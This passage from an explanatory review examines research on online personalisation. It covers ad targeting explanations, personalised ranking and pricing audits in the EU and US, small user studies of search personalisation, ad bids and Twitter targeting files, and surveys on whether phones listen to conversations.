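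Castleman and Korolova suspect that the "See less" control no longer fits how Meta chooses ads. The control stops advertisers from targeting a user by an interest in the topic. But since 2022, advertisers have been able to let Meta's AI choose the audience, and it can pick the same user without the advertiser naming any interest. This would also explain the vague reasons given for local ads. The researchers couldn't confirm this explanation because Meta doesn't reveal which ads use the AI system.

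### Tracing one ad to a cause

The reader in the first section sees an ad for running shoes beside an article about marathons. An experiment like AdFisher's could show that a history of reading about running makes the ad more likely to appear. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the shoe company had asked to target runners or the platform had selected them, or whether this reader saw the ad because of that history.

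eyeWnder made it possible to examine an ad on a user's own screen. If the ad had followed her across several sites and few other people had seen it, someone had probably targeted her. The counts would be much the same whether she was targeted for visiting a shoe shop, for an interest in running or for her age.

If the researchers bought a shoe ad themselves, they would know its targeting criteria. They could vary the picture while keeping the budget, timing and audience the same, and attribute any change in who saw the ad to the platform's delivery system. But they would only have evidence about their own ad, and the shoe company might have used different criteria.

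The platform's explanation of an ad might give one of the company's real criteria, which outside tests can't observe directly. But it might omit the most important one, and it wouldn't necessarily explain why the platform chose a particular user over other eligible people. Researchers would need the platform's auction records to determine that.

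## Users and recorded pages compared: search and online shopping

The European Commission's *Consumer market study on online market segmentation through personalised pricing/offers* (2018) combined a survey, an audit and an experiment. The consultancies LE Europe, Deloitte and Ipsos carried it out, according to London Economics (2018). They studied targeted ads, personalised ranking (when a shopping site changes the order of its products for different shoppers) and personalised pricing (when it charges them different prices for the same product).

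- For the survey, 21,734 people answered questions online, across all 28 countries then in the EU.
- For the audit, mystery shoppers, who pose as ordinary customers, visited 160 shopping websites in eight of those countries. They looked for televisions, sports shoes, hotel rooms and airline tickets.
- For the experiment, in mid-2017, people in the same eight countries shopped on a simulated site where the researchers controlled the personalisation.

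The mystery shoppers recorded their own visits, not those of the survey respondents. The study can therefore compare what shoppers in general report with what websites in general do, but it can't show whether any one respondent was right.

### Ranking often changed, but prices rarely did

The mystery shoppers found personalised ranking on 61% of the websites. It was most common on sites selling airline tickets (92%) and hotel rooms (76%), and less common on those selling sports shoes (41%) and televisions (36%).

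The researchers compared visits in which a site could personalise prices with visits set up to prevent it. The prices of identical products differed in only 6% of these comparisons, and where they differed, the median difference was less than 1.6%. The European Commission found no evidence of consistent and systematic personalised pricing.

It also warned readers to interpret the price results with care, because personalisation techniques were developing quickly and hard to detect. Shops also use dynamic pricing software, which changes a price for everyone as demand or stock changes. Some of the 6% may have been dynamic pricing, and the shoppers may have missed some personalised prices.

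### What shoppers said about prices

*Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (Gonzaga, 2018), a background note for the OECD, gives the survey's results on pricing. Of all respondents, 12% said they had had bad experiences related to personalised pricing, 66% said they had not, and 22% didn't know. Among the 9,798 people who had some understanding of the practice, 20% reported bad experiences. The 12% and 20% figures imply that only about 5% of the other respondents did.

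People who understand personalised pricing may be better at spotting it. They may also be quicker to blame it when a price goes up for another reason, or they may have read about it because of a bad experience. It is similarly unclear from Pew's 2012 survey why graduates noticed more targeted ads.

The 12% is a share of people, who may have been thinking of years of shopping, while the audit's 6% is a share of single price comparisons. If a shopper had a 6% chance of meeting a price difference on each purchase, independently of the others, the chance of meeting at least one in 12 purchases would be 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%. So 12% of people could easily have met a price difference, and the gap between the two figures does not show that shoppers exaggerate.

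The small size of the differences is a better reason for doubt. Few people would notice a 1.6% change without a second page to compare, and fewer would call it a bad experience. Gonzaga lists the survey result among the evidence that personalised pricing was already happening to some extent, but this evidence is weak because shoppers rarely know what anyone else was charged.

The survey also asked for an overall opinion of each practice:

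| | Mainly benefits | Mainly disadvantages | Both | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Personalised ranking** | 9% | 28% | 49% | 14% |
| **Targeted advertising** | 9% | 29% | 51% | 11% |
| **Personalised pricing** | 8% | 33% | 36% | 24% |

The share of people who saw mainly benefits was similar for personalised ranking and personalised pricing, as was the share who saw mainly disadvantages. Yet the mystery shoppers had found personalised ranking on most websites and hardly any sign of personalised pricing. Fewer people saw both benefits and disadvantages in pricing than in ranking, and more didn't know. People can dislike the idea of personalised prices without having encountered them, so these opinions can't be used to estimate how common either practice was.

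Respondents to the same survey were much more confident about ads, with 71% saying that, in their experience, most or nearly all websites used targeted advertising. The Commission's headline audit results cover ranking and prices, so they cannot be used to check this perception.

### Telling people that a page is personalised

In the experiment, the researchers knew what personalisation each page contained because they had built the pages. They told each participant about their supposed earlier searches, then asked them to buy one of eight products on a simulated search site. Depending on the scenario, the site raised or lowered prices, chose results using the participant's browser or search history, or showed targeted ads.

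The researchers also varied how openly the site disclosed this. In the clearer versions, the page might include a notice that the site had recommended some results as the most relevant, or the line "based on your previous purchases/history" under a product.

With more disclosure, the share of participants who correctly identified personalised ranking rose from 29% to 40%. Most still missed it, even though it was more or less disclosed on the page. Disclosure made little difference for personalised prices and targeted ads.

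A personalised price may be especially hard to recognise because it looks like any other price. Even an explicit notice didn't help, perhaps because participants didn't read it or didn't connect it with the price.

The 29% and 40% also measure only how often people recognised personalised pages. If clearer notices had made everyone more suspicious, including people whose results were not personalised, the share of correct answers on personalised pages would still have risen, even though people were no better at telling the two kinds of page apart. A test of accuracy also needs to measure how often people wrongly thought a page was personalised.

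Personalisation may still have affected what people bought. London Economics reports that consumers may be more likely to buy personalised products when a site targets both its ads and its offers.

### What the 61% includes

A website counted towards the 61% if it changed the order of its products based on the shopper's past behaviour, such as earlier visits and clicks, or on how the shopper reached the site, for example through a search engine, a price-comparison site or a mobile phone.

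Suppose a man clicks on a hotel on a comparison site, and the booking site he lands on puts that hotel at the top of its list. An audit that counts access routes would record this as personalised ranking. He would probably say that the site had shown him what he clicked on. The link he followed is information about what he had just done, so the ranking fits the first section's broad definition of personalisation, but only just.

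Many people probably take "personalised" to mean based on their history or profile. The finding that 61% of the 160 sites personalised their rankings combines history with access routes, so it doesn't show how many sites used shoppers' history or profiles. A shopper who believes that most sites ignore their history could therefore be right.

### An American audit that almost asked

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues audited ten large US retailers and six travel sites in spring 2014 for *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. Several of them had worked on the web search audit that found an 11.7-point difference on Google, and they used much the same method. They paid 300 Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to search for products, hotels or rental cars, and again compared each page with two controls, this time from browsers with no cookies.

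The workers' pages differed from the controls by more than noise on four of the retailers and five of the travel sites. Most sites showed different prices for fewer than 0.5% of products. On the sites that exceeded that level, the workers' prices were higher on average than the controls', sometimes by hundreds of dollars. In one case, a worker's page listed a hotel at $633 while both controls showed $565.

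The American total of nine sites out of 16 (56%) and the Commission's 61% are close but measure different things. The American total includes prices as well as ranking, and none of the workers used a phone. All the searches came from one address in Boston, which removed any effect of location. The researchers also left out airline tickets, the product for which the Commission later found the most personalised ranking.

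In a short survey before the searches, the researchers asked the workers only whether they had an account with each site or had bought something there. If the researchers had also asked whether the workers thought each site adjusted its results or prices for them, they could have checked 300 people's beliefs against the pages those people saw.

### Differences a shopper could and couldn't see

To find out what caused the differences, the researchers ran searches from synthetic accounts. Some of the differences were visible to users. Cheaptickets and its sister site Orbitz gave logged-in users an average of $12 off about 5% of hotels and labelled these prices "Members Only". A user who reported that discount as personalised pricing would be correct.

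Travelocity also cut the price of about 5% of hotels by around $15 for people using Apple's mobile browser. The page did not indicate the discount, so someone booking on an iPhone would have had to compare prices on another device to discover it.

Expedia's results were the most confusing. Two identically configured browsers never got matching pages, which would normally mean a lot of noise, but each browser consistently matched certain others that had nothing obvious in common with it. The researchers guessed that Expedia was using cookies to assign visitors randomly to groups for an A/B test. As they predicted, a browser that deleted its cookies after every search moved between groups, with 62% of its results matching one group, 21% a second and 9% a third.

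More than 60% of the results shown to one group differed from those shown to the others, and two of the groups saw more expensive hotels near the top. Hannak and colleagues call this a new form of personalisation because it depends on a cookie in the user's browser. Under the definition used here it isn't personalisation, because the site assigned visitors to groups at random rather than using anything it knew about them. Two friends in different groups who compared their screens would have seen a large, lasting difference and could easily have blamed their browsing histories.

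Expedia confirmed the tests when the researchers contacted it, and Orbitz confirmed its members' deals. But Expedia denied charging people different prices for rental cars and could not explain why the data suggested it did.

Amazon shoppers had the same problem in 2000. Gonzaga recounts that a customer deleted the cookies on the computer and found that prices for products such as DVDs fell. Amazon said it had been running a random price test, and refunded customers who had overpaid. The customer was right that the prices differed, but could not tell from two screens whether Amazon was charging regular customers more or varying prices at random.

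Audits can miss personalised prices too. Hannak and colleagues compared the prices listed in search results and left out coupons. A shopper who gets a personal discount code by email may reasonably say that the shop personalises its prices, even though such an audit would find the same list price for everyone.

### Prices in Europe since the Commission's study

Other European audits have mostly matched the Commission's findings on prices. Another OECD (2018) paper lists official studies in Britain and France between 2013 and 2018 that found no evidence of personalised pricing. *Personalised Pricing in German E-Commerce*, by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale Brandenburg, reports no personalised pricing at the large majority of the 16 retailers it monitored, though two set prices by location, which counts as personalisation under the broad definition.

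The EU has since added a duty to tell consumers when a price is personalised, as *German study finds no evidence of personalised pricing* (2021) explains. This led to a case against the shopping platform Wish, which was personalising prices without disclosing it, a practice the audits had missed. The Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, demanded that Wish disclose this, but Wish instead stopped personalising prices in the EU on 25 May 2022. Leiden Law Blog's *Personalised pricing is happening* calls this the first case exposed by a European consumer authority. A shopper who suspected Wish of personalising prices would have been right, regardless of what audits of other shops had found.

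A study of the dating app Tinder also found hidden personalised pricing, according to the consumer group Euroconsumers. Consumers International and the Mozilla Foundation had about 100 people in each of six countries act as mystery shoppers, and also surveyed them. Of these people, 97% voiced some concern about personalised pricing. People can be concerned about the practice without believing that their own price was personalised, so the survey can't show how many had guessed correctly.

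The law firm Freshfields, summarising a later European Commission review of consumer law, reports that studies in 2018 and 2022 found no systematic personalised pricing, but that 74% of people in a 2023 survey believed companies had misused their data to personalise offers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because "offers" can include which products a site puts first, and the 2018 audit found personalised ranking on most sites. An audit of pages can't determine whether such ranking is a misuse of data.

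### Officials rate their own search results

The web search studies that pair users' judgments with recorded pages are much smaller. For *You can't see what you can't see*, Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) recruited 30 public officials in New Zealand, 16 of them from one organisation. Each official made two Google searches on their work computer, one they had made before and one that was new but relevant to their job.

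The researchers ran the same searches at the same time in two other ways. One used a fresh virtual machine, which works like a new computer with no history but still revealed its country. The other used Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, to search Startpage, which returns Google's results without identifying the user. The officials then rated the top ten links from each search as relevant, maybe relevant or not relevant.

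The paper's headline is that personalisation may hide up to 20% of relevant information. This comes from the links that officials rated relevant but that were missing from their personalised page:

| Where the missing links came from | Repeated search | New search |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh virtual machine** | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| **Startpage through Tor** | 16.7% | 20.3% |

The virtual machine is the better comparison because it used Google itself from the same country, whereas Startpage through Tor changed the search engine's interface, the apparent location and the browser. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the virtual machine's results scored close to 0.8 against the officials' own, while those from Startpage never reached 0.4. Some of the 20% is therefore probably due to Startpage and Tor rather than to turning personalisation off.

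Even the 6% to 7% may include differences unrelated to personalisation, because the researchers did not run a duplicate search to measure how much results vary without it. The headline finding also counts only the relevant links missing from the personalised page. An official who switched to the unpersonalised page may have lost other useful links that only the personalised page contained.

The ratings were also noisy. When the same link appeared in two of an official's lists, the official rated it differently 16% to 20% of the time. Repeated ratings, like duplicate searches, measure noise, and here the noise was about as large as the headline effect.

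Lai and Luczak-Roesch also conclude that most participants were unaware that personalisation might be a problem. But the survey results they report cover how often people used Google, whether they turned to it first or compared it with other search engines, and how their work would suffer without it. Someone can rely heavily on Google and still know that it tailors results. The study pairs pages with judgments of relevance, but not with beliefs about personalisation.

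### Students who saved time and didn't say so

Salehi, Du and Ashman, in *Personalised Web search and user satisfaction* (2020), asked 28 university students to complete two search tasks each. One task was to find the third most common language among winners of the Nobel Prize in Literature, and another was to find an interesting fact about cholesterol. Students did one task logged in to a Google account they had used for at least a year, and the other on Startpage through Tor, with their location set outside Australia. Half started with Google and half with Startpage.

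After each task, the students rated their answer, the time it took, the relevance of the results and the overall experience from 1 to 5. The median was 4 on every question for both kinds of search. But screen recordings showed that with personalised search, students finished 42 seconds (12%) sooner on average and clicked on about three links instead of four.

Salehi and colleagues suggest that the students didn't notice the time they had saved, or didn't care. Either is possible, but the saving itself is uncertain, because the paper reports only averages and the spread around them, and doesn't test whether a gap this size could be chance in a group of 28. The researchers subtracted the delays that Tor caused from the search times, but they couldn't correct the ratings for any annoyance those delays caused. The students rated the unpersonalised search as highly as Google even though it loaded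 more slowly.

The tasks also offered little scope for personalisation. The web search audits found the largest differences in searches for local shops and services, whereas a fact about cholesterol does not depend on the searcher's location. Students looking for a nearby pharmacy might have had a clear preference.

In an earlier study of 120 academic searches, the same three researchers found that only 53% of links appeared in both the personalised and the unpersonalised results. The Mechanical Turk audit found far less variation on Google, at 11.7 percentage points. It used fresh Google accounts as controls and subtracted the noise floor, which probably explains much of the gap.

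The officials and students total 58 people in two countries. None of them had to say whether a particular page was personalised, so neither study can show how often people judge that correctly. Both studies also predate AI Overviews. Researchers could now run a better test by using Google's "Try without" link to show people both versions of a results page, unlabelled, and asking which one Google had tailored to them. They would need to repeat each search to measure noise, and both pages would still use the person's location.

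## Users and recorded data compared: advertising

Several advertising studies have asked people about ads or data from their own browsers and accounts, so researchers can compare the answers with a record of what each person received. These records vary a lot in quality. Some researchers knew the price of each ad, others had the platform's own list of targeting criteria, and one team had little more than a screenshot.

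### Rating ads with known prices

For *What Factors Affect Targeting and Bids in Online Advertising?* (2022), Zeng, McAmis and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 286 people in the United States who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In December 2021, they all visited the same ten websites, including Business Insider, the Detroit News and Speedtest. A browser extension recorded the ads on each page, then reloaded the page and recorded a second set. Because everyone visited the same sites, contextual targeting alone could not explain differences between participants' ads.

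The extension recorded 41,032 ads. For some of them it also captured the winning bid, the amount the advertiser offered to pay to show the ad. Many websites use a script to request bids from several ad companies at once, a method called header bidding, and an extension can read the replies. Advertisers quote bids per thousand showings, so a bid of $5 means half a cent to show an ad once. The researchers had winning bids, averaging $5.47, for 7,117 ads that appeared on the page.

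Participants then looked at up to eight of these ads from their own browsing. They rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each ad was, how "personalized or targeted" it was to them, and how likely they were to click on it. They also said whether they had clicked on the ad before, viewed the product or its website, or bought the product.

Participants rated about 1,750 ads, and most of the ratings were low. More than 40% of the ads got the lowest score for targeting, and 10% or fewer got the highest. Scores for relevance and clicking were similarly low. Participants remembered earlier contact with the product or website for 18.3% of the ads and were not sure for 5%.

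The researchers estimated how each answer related to the winning bid, after accounting for the website, the bidder, the type of ad, the participant and their demographics. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Participant's answer | Difference in bid per thousand showings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Had earlier contact (compared with "no")** | +$1.07 | $0.32 to $1.83 |
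| **Not sure about earlier contact (compared with "no")** | +$1.45 | $0.34 to $2.56 |
| **One point higher on targeting** | +$0.24 | −$0.08 to $0.56 |
| **One point higher on relevance** | −$0.07 | −$0.39 to $0.25 |
| **One point higher on likelihood of clicking** | −$0.21 | −$0.52 to $0.10 |

One caption in the paper gives $1.36 for the first figure, but the regression results and the main text both give $1.07.

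Advertisers therefore bid more for people who remembered earlier contact, which is consistent with retargeting. The rise for "not sure" answers was larger, but it comes from fewer than 100 ads, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. Some unsure participants may have visited the advertiser's site and forgotten, but a cookie would still have identified them to the advertiser.

The study found no detectable relation between perceived targeting and bids, but it could have missed one, because the range of its estimate allows a gap of more than $2 between ads with the lowest and highest targeting scores. The model also included earlier contact as a separate factor. Someone who sees an ad for a perfume they looked at last week will probably report the visit and also give the ad a high targeting score. The $0.24 estimate therefore covers only what the targeting score adds beyond the answer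 about earlier contact.

### Why a high bid doesn't prove targeting

A bid is indirect evidence of targeting because advertisers have many reasons to pay more. The average winning bid was $9.95 on Speedtest and $2.44 on the website of KTLA, a local television station. An internet provider may pay extra to reach anyone testing their connection, without knowing anything else about them. Bids may also have been unusually high because the study took place just before Christmas. A low bid doesn't rule out targeting either, since an advertiser can win cheaply if nobody else wants to reach that person.

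The most expensive ads included seven for the same Yves Saint Laurent perfume, all shown to one participant, with bids of $45 to $66. This participant had visited the product's website before and gave the ad the highest score on every scale. Another participant got four ads for the survey company SurveyMonkey, with bids of $44 to $53, but said they had never visited its website and gave the ad 2 out of 5 for targeting. They may have forgotten a visit, or SurveyMonkey may have chosen them for some other reason. Zeng and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had neither the advertisers' criteria nor the ad companies' profiles of the participants.

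Participants rated 40 of the 127 ads with bids above $20. These ads averaged 2.65 for perceived targeting, somewhat higher than the 2.22 for the other ads but still below the middle of the scale.

Many of the low scores may also have been correct. The clearest pattern in the recorded ads was contextual, meaning that the ads matched the site's content. For example, ads for courses and colleges made up 11% of ads on US News, which is known for its college rankings, and less than 3% on every other site. A participant who saw a college ad on US News and said it was not targeted "to you" could well have been right.

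### Which ads people rated

The 40% figure isn't an estimate of how much targeting people perceive on the web as a whole, partly because participants could rate only ads with a winning bid from header bidding, about 17% of those collected. Medication ads made up a larger share of these ads than of the rest (7.2% compared with 1.8%), and job ads a smaller share (0.5% compared with 3.8%).

For each participant, the software ranked the eligible ads by price and picked eight at even intervals from cheapest to most expensive. This gave everyone ads with a range of bids to rate, which suits a study comparing bids with beliefs. It also always included each person's most expensive ad. A typical participant had about 25 eligible ads, so this ad made up about 4% of the eligible ads but 12.5% of those selected.

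The effect on the overall scores was probably small, because ads with bids above $20 made up 2.3% of the rated ads and 1.8% of all ads with bids. The choice of websites may matter more. The study also excluded ad-blocker users, who may have different views on targeting.

### Twitter's record of why each ad appeared

*What Twitter Knows* (Wei, Stamos and colleagues, 2020) had much better evidence of targeting. Twitter, now X, let users download a file listing the ads they had received in the previous 90 days and the targeting criteria for each. The researchers used Prolific to recruit 231 people in the United States and Britain, who requested their files, uploaded the advertising data and completed a survey.

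The files covered 240,651 ads and 30 types of targeting. Some types were familiar, such as age and interests. Others were less so:

- **Uploaded lists.** As on Facebook, advertisers can upload lists of particular people to target.
- **Follower lookalikes.** Twitter finds people who resemble the followers of a particular account, such as Netflix's.
- **Behaviours.** Twitter sorts people into groups such as those "likely to switch cell phone providers".
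- **Mobile audiences.** The advertiser reaches people who have installed or used its app.

The survey covered the 16 most common types. Each participant saw Twitter's names for up to four types found in their own file and explained what they thought each name meant.

| Targeting type | Participants who explained it correctly |
|---|---|
| **Age, gender, location, keywords** | Nearly all |
| **Interests** | 93% |
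| **Language** | 64% |
| **Uploaded lists** | 4% |
| **Behaviours** | 3% |
| **Mobile audiences** | None |

Targeting based on uploaded lists or behaviours can use offline information, but most people described only online activity. Some thought "language" targeting meant writing ads in the style they used themselves, and one person thought "platform" meant political views rather than the type of device.

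These answers partly reflect whether people understand Twitter's jargon. Someone may know that shops give customer lists to social networks and still not guess that Twitter calls this a "tailored audience". The researchers also did not ask participants why they thought they had received a particular ad before showing them the criteria. The study therefore can't show how often people guess correctly, even though the files contained the information needed to check.

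Many participants might have struggled with such a question anyway. When shown the names of ten companies that had advertised to them in the previous 90 days, they recognised an average of 1.6. People in the ad-swapping experiment also failed to recognise most of the ads that had been on their screens.

### What people thought of the criteria

After explaining each name, participants read the correct definition and saw examples from their own file. They then said whether they found that type of targeting fair, were comfortable with it and wanted ads chosen that way.

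Participants were most likely to call targeting fair when it used language (86%), age (72%) or interests (69%). Fewer than half said this of uploaded lists, follower lookalikes, behaviours or events (such as an interest in the Women's World Cup). Uploaded lists were rated worst, with opinion about evenly split. Participants had already read the definitions, so confusion about the names is unlikely to explain the dislike.

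Uploaded lists warrant caution. One in the files was called "Christian Audience to Exclude", and another's name included "Nissan_AfricanAmericans". Twitter's policies banned targeting by religion or race, but an advertiser can compile a list elsewhere and give it a harmless name. A person who sees the resulting car ad cannot tell that they were on such a list.

Participants also rated how accurately one example from their file described them. More than half strongly agreed that their example was accurate for age, gender, language, location and device. More than half strongly disagreed for retargeting, visits to advertisers' websites and mobile audiences. This is odd, because these three types are supposed to record what the person has done.

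Some people had probably forgotten what they had done, but the labels were also hard to judge. A retargeting label might consist only of the words "Retargeting campaign engager" and a number, which few people would recognise as a description of themselves.

Twitter could also be wrong about its users. It guessed the gender of people who hadn't stated it, and had treated about a fifth of participants as male for some ads and female for others. If a woman's file listed her as "male", she would be right to call it inaccurate, but the file would still correctly record the criterion Twitter had used to target ads at her.

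People were more likely to want ads based on an example if they thought it described them accurately, with a strong correlation of 0.73. For *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues had 200 people use a browser extension for a week. Its fullest version showed what trackers could learn about them, including their sleeping habits and their most sensitive interests. Participants found the more accurate displays creepier, which seems to conflict with the first result.

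Both results could be right, because Wei and colleagues asked about one criterion at a time, such as an interest in comedy, while the extension built a more revealing picture from a week of browsing. A person may be happy for an advertiser to know one true thing about them but uneasy about a company knowing when they go to bed.

### Guessing what Google learned from a search

*How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* (Farke, Balash and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2022 study of 170 Google users in the United States. Participants saw up to nine of their own past activities on Google Search, YouTube and Google Maps, some from the previous week and others about three or 18 months old. For each activity, they entered the advertising interests they thought Google had learned from it. They could choose from Google's own list of about 2,450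 categories or write their own labels.

Participants entered 3,325 labels. Of these, 700 (21%) appeared on the person's Ad Settings page, where Google listed the interests it had assigned to them. The match rate depends heavily on which labels count:

| Labels included | Matches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **All labels** | 700 of 3,325 | 21% |
| **Only from people with ad personalisation turned on** | 700 of 2,615 | 27% |
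| **Also leaving out labels that weren't Google categories** | 700 of 2,036 | 34% |

The first row includes 37 people who had turned ad personalisation off. Google listed no interests for them, so their labels could not match. The last row is the fairest test of whether people could predict Google's choices, because Google could assign only categories on its list.

Many of the participants' labels that didn't match Google's were more specific, such as "Minecraft", or too broad to be informative, such as "Maps". Others were sensitive subjects, such as depression, that Google does not allow as advertising categories. Participants found activities on Google Maps especially hard to label and often wrote things like "street" or "driving directions".

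A match doesn't prove that a participant guessed correctly. The typical participant had 180 interests on their page, and Google might have inferred the matching one from something else they had done. A guess that didn't match could still be right, because the page may not have shown everything Google used. In the AdFisher experiments, visiting addiction websites changed the ads that browsers received, but the Ad Settings page listed no interests.

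Participants later saw their real lists. Of the 133 who had one, 65 rated it moderately or extremely accurate, 50 somewhat accurate, and 18 slightly or not at all accurate. They had failed to predict most of Google's labels, but many thought the labels fitted them. For example, someone who labels a search with a football team's name can reasonably accept "sports" as accurate.

Labelling the activities had no significant effect on how concerned people were about Google's data collection, but seeing the real list did. After seeing it, 46 people were less concerned than they had been just before, and 12 were more concerned. Some said the interests were too general to worry about, and others said Google had got them wrong.

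Farke and colleagues call this the "generic paradox". Each interest looks harmless on its own, but 180 of them together can describe someone in detail. The explanation is plausible, although the study had no comparison group and participants were answering the same question for the third time. If it is right, people who see a vague record may feel reassured without learning much about how Google uses their data.

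### Reading the activity log itself

Google's interest labels come largely from its log of what people do while signed in. For *Users' Activity Logs*, Alashwali (2026) interviewed 30 Google users in Saudi Arabia to examine how people understand this log. During the interviews, participants opened their accounts and looked at what Google had saved. The interviews took place in August 2021, before Google used connected apps in AI Mode.

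Most participants knew little about Google's data practices or the settings that control the log. One man had expected something like it to exist but was still surprised to see his activity stored. By default, Google kept web and app activity for 18 months and YouTube history for 36 months, and most participants disliked these periods.

Several people confused the log Google keeps in their account with their browser history. When asked how they protected their privacy while using Google, they mentioned clearing their browser history, private browsing or a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address. None of these erases what Google has already saved to an account.

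This confusion could easily lead people to explain an ad wrongly. A man who searches for tents, clears his browser history and sees a tent ad the next day may decide that the search can't be the cause, even though Google could still have it in its log. The interviews can't show how often this happens, because nobody recorded the ads the participants saw.

Opinions of tailored ads were mixed. One woman said the ads had helped her find products on a cheaper site, while another participant had not seen an ad worth opening in ten years. Most participants thought it was unacceptable for Google to use their web and app activity for advertising. The interviewer recruited them through her university, social media and WhatsApp groups, so their views may not represent those of Saudi users in general.

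### When people want an explanation

In *When and Why Do People Want Ad Targeting Explanations?*, Lee, Logas and colleagues had 60 Prolific participants spend four weeks using a Firefox extension that recorded ads as they browsed. Up to six times a day, the extension showed them a recent ad with the page it had appeared on and asked what they thought of it. They had to answer within two hours of seeing the ad and could skip any they didn't remember. This avoids much of the memory problem in surveys that ask about ads in general.

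After removing duplicates, mistakes and the first three days of answers, the researchers had responses about 4,251 ads. Participants wanted to know why they had been targeted with 1,281 of them (30%). This share varied widely between participants, with an average of 33% per person.

Surprise was the best predictor of whether someone wanted an explanation of an ad. For each extra point on a five-point scale of how unexpected the ad was, the odds of wanting one more than tripled. Finding an ad creepy also raised the odds, but by less. Once the researchers took people's reactions to the ad into account, general concern about privacy made no significant difference.

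Some of the 36 participants who were interviewed said they wanted to test a theory, for example that their phone was sharing data with their computer. Others had received an ad that seemed badly wrong for them. One man, for example, saw an ad for women's underwear. Some hoped to find out which data to delete so that the ad would go away.

People who didn't want an explanation often felt they already knew why they saw the ad. One woman attributed a job ad to her husband's browsing, and another participant thought a video game ad had appeared because Halloween was coming. Others weren't interested, or felt they could do nothing about targeting.

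The confident participants may have been right, but the researchers had no record of how advertisers had chosen the ads. A person who is sure of a wrong explanation has little reason to click on the "Why am I seeing this?" links that platforms offer, so the links may miss many of the people they could correct.

The researchers also presented every ad as targeted, although they knew that some weren't. Participants then said which kinds of information they thought the advertiser had used:

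- Browsing information, for 68% of the ads
- Location, for 40%
- Demographic information, for 38%
- Information about their computer, for 20%
- Information that identified them personally, for 16%

Participants could answer "none", but the questions had already told them that the ad was targeted. Zeng and colleagues asked how targeted each ad was, and more than 40% of ads got the lowest score. The two studies used different ads, websites and participants, so we can't be sure that the wording explains the whole contrast. Still, the 68% is best read as people's guesses about how an ad was targeted after they were told that it was, not as the share of ads they would have called targeted without being told.

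### What each study could check

None of these studies had a full record of why an ad appeared.

| Study | What people judged | What the researchers could compare it with | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zeng and colleagues** | How targeted an ad was | The winning bid | The advertiser's criteria and a record of earlier visits |
| **Wei and colleagues** | What targeting criteria meant and whether they were accurate | Twitter's list of criteria for each ad | Where the data came from and why Twitter chose this person over others |
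| **Farke and colleagues** | What Google had learned from an activity | Google's list of the person's interests | Which activity led to each interest and which ads used it |
| **Alashwali** | What Google saved and how to control it | The log in the person's account | Google's inferences and the ads |
| **Lee and colleagues** | What data an advertiser had used | A picture of the ad and the page | Any evidence of targeting |

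The study of bids relied on participants even for its evidence of retargeting, and did not check their browsing histories. Advertisers paid $1.07 more when participants remembered earlier contact, but that difference doesn't measure how accurate the memories were.

Twitter's files came closest to the ground truth, but the researchers couldn't tell at first whether the criteria listed for an ad were those the user had matched or all those the advertiser had chosen. Some ads listed income brackets that couldn't both apply to one person. Twitter took more than four and a half months to give a useful answer, which was that the user had matched everything listed. By then the survey was over, and the researchers had told participants only that advertisers "may" have used the criteria.

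The files also left out ad delivery, so they couldn't show why Twitter chose one matching user over another. Many uploaded lists had coded names that didn't show who was on them or how the advertiser had got the data. Explanations beside individual ads usually give less detail than the files did. Twitter's typically mentioned only interests and location, and Facebook's often left out criteria the advertiser had used. The extension that Reitinger and colleagues built collected Google's explanations, but it could analyse just under half the ads people received.

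Even a complete list of targeting criteria wouldn't settle whether a person was right to say an ad was meant for them. The most common age criterion in the Twitter files was "18 and up", and the most common language was English. An ad with only those two criteria counts as targeted in Twitter's records, but a user who says it was meant for everybody has understood it well enough.

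## Testing what users suspect

Users rarely find out why an ad appeared, but they may notice a pattern. When other people report similar cases, users begin to suspect that the system works in a particular way. Testing that suspicion requires a controlled comparison that changes only the suspected cause, and even then the result may be inconclusive.

### How many people think their phone is listening

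Two friends talk about air fryers over dinner, and the next morning one of them sees an ad for an air fryer, though she doesn't remember searching for one. Claire Segijn, a communication researcher at the University of Minnesota, began studying stories like this after repeatedly hearing them from students and colleagues, according to the university's *The Silent Eavesdropper*.

For *My phone must be listening!*, Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025) surveyed 886 daily smartphone users online in three countries in spring 2023. They asked respondents whether they had ever received an ad for something they had recently talked about offline. Respondents explained in their own words how they thought this worked, then rated several possible explanations.

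| | United States | Netherlands | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had received such an ad** | 78% | 67% | 53% |
| **Brought up listening unprompted (of those who had received one)** | 47% | 20% | 28% |
| **Rated listening at least somewhat likely (of everyone)** | 72% | 56% | 57% |

People could rate several explanations as likely, so the last row doesn't show how many think listening is the main one. In all three countries, "my prior online activities" had a higher average rating than listening. The unprompted figures are probably a little low, because the researchers didn't count people who only hinted at listening.

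People believed more strongly that their phones were listening if they had noticed such ads more often, had heard more stories from others, or had seen the ad sooner after the conversation. Belief was also stronger among people inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but had no clear relation to how good people thought they were with technology. These are correlations, and people who already suspect their phones may look harder for ads that match their conversations.

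Some matches between conversations and ads will happen by chance. Suppose a person talks about ten products or places a day, and each has a 1% chance of turning up in an ad that day for unrelated reasons. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The person will probably remember the match and forget the hundreds of topics that never appeared in an ad. Matches should be even more common in practice, because people talk about things they have also looked up online.

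### Searching apps for recorded sound

In The CyberWire's podcast *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018), the computer scientist Christo Wilson described a "persistent rumor that our smartphones are surveilling us". He and his colleagues had looked for evidence of such surveillance in the data that apps send out.

In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined the code of 17,260 Android apps from Google Play and three Chinese app stores. About 44% requested permission to use the microphone. The researchers then ran 9,100 apps, chosen mainly because they seemed able to leak recordings, on ten real phones. Software tapped around each app at random for up to 16 minutes while the researchers captured the app's internet traffic and searched it for sound, pictures and video.

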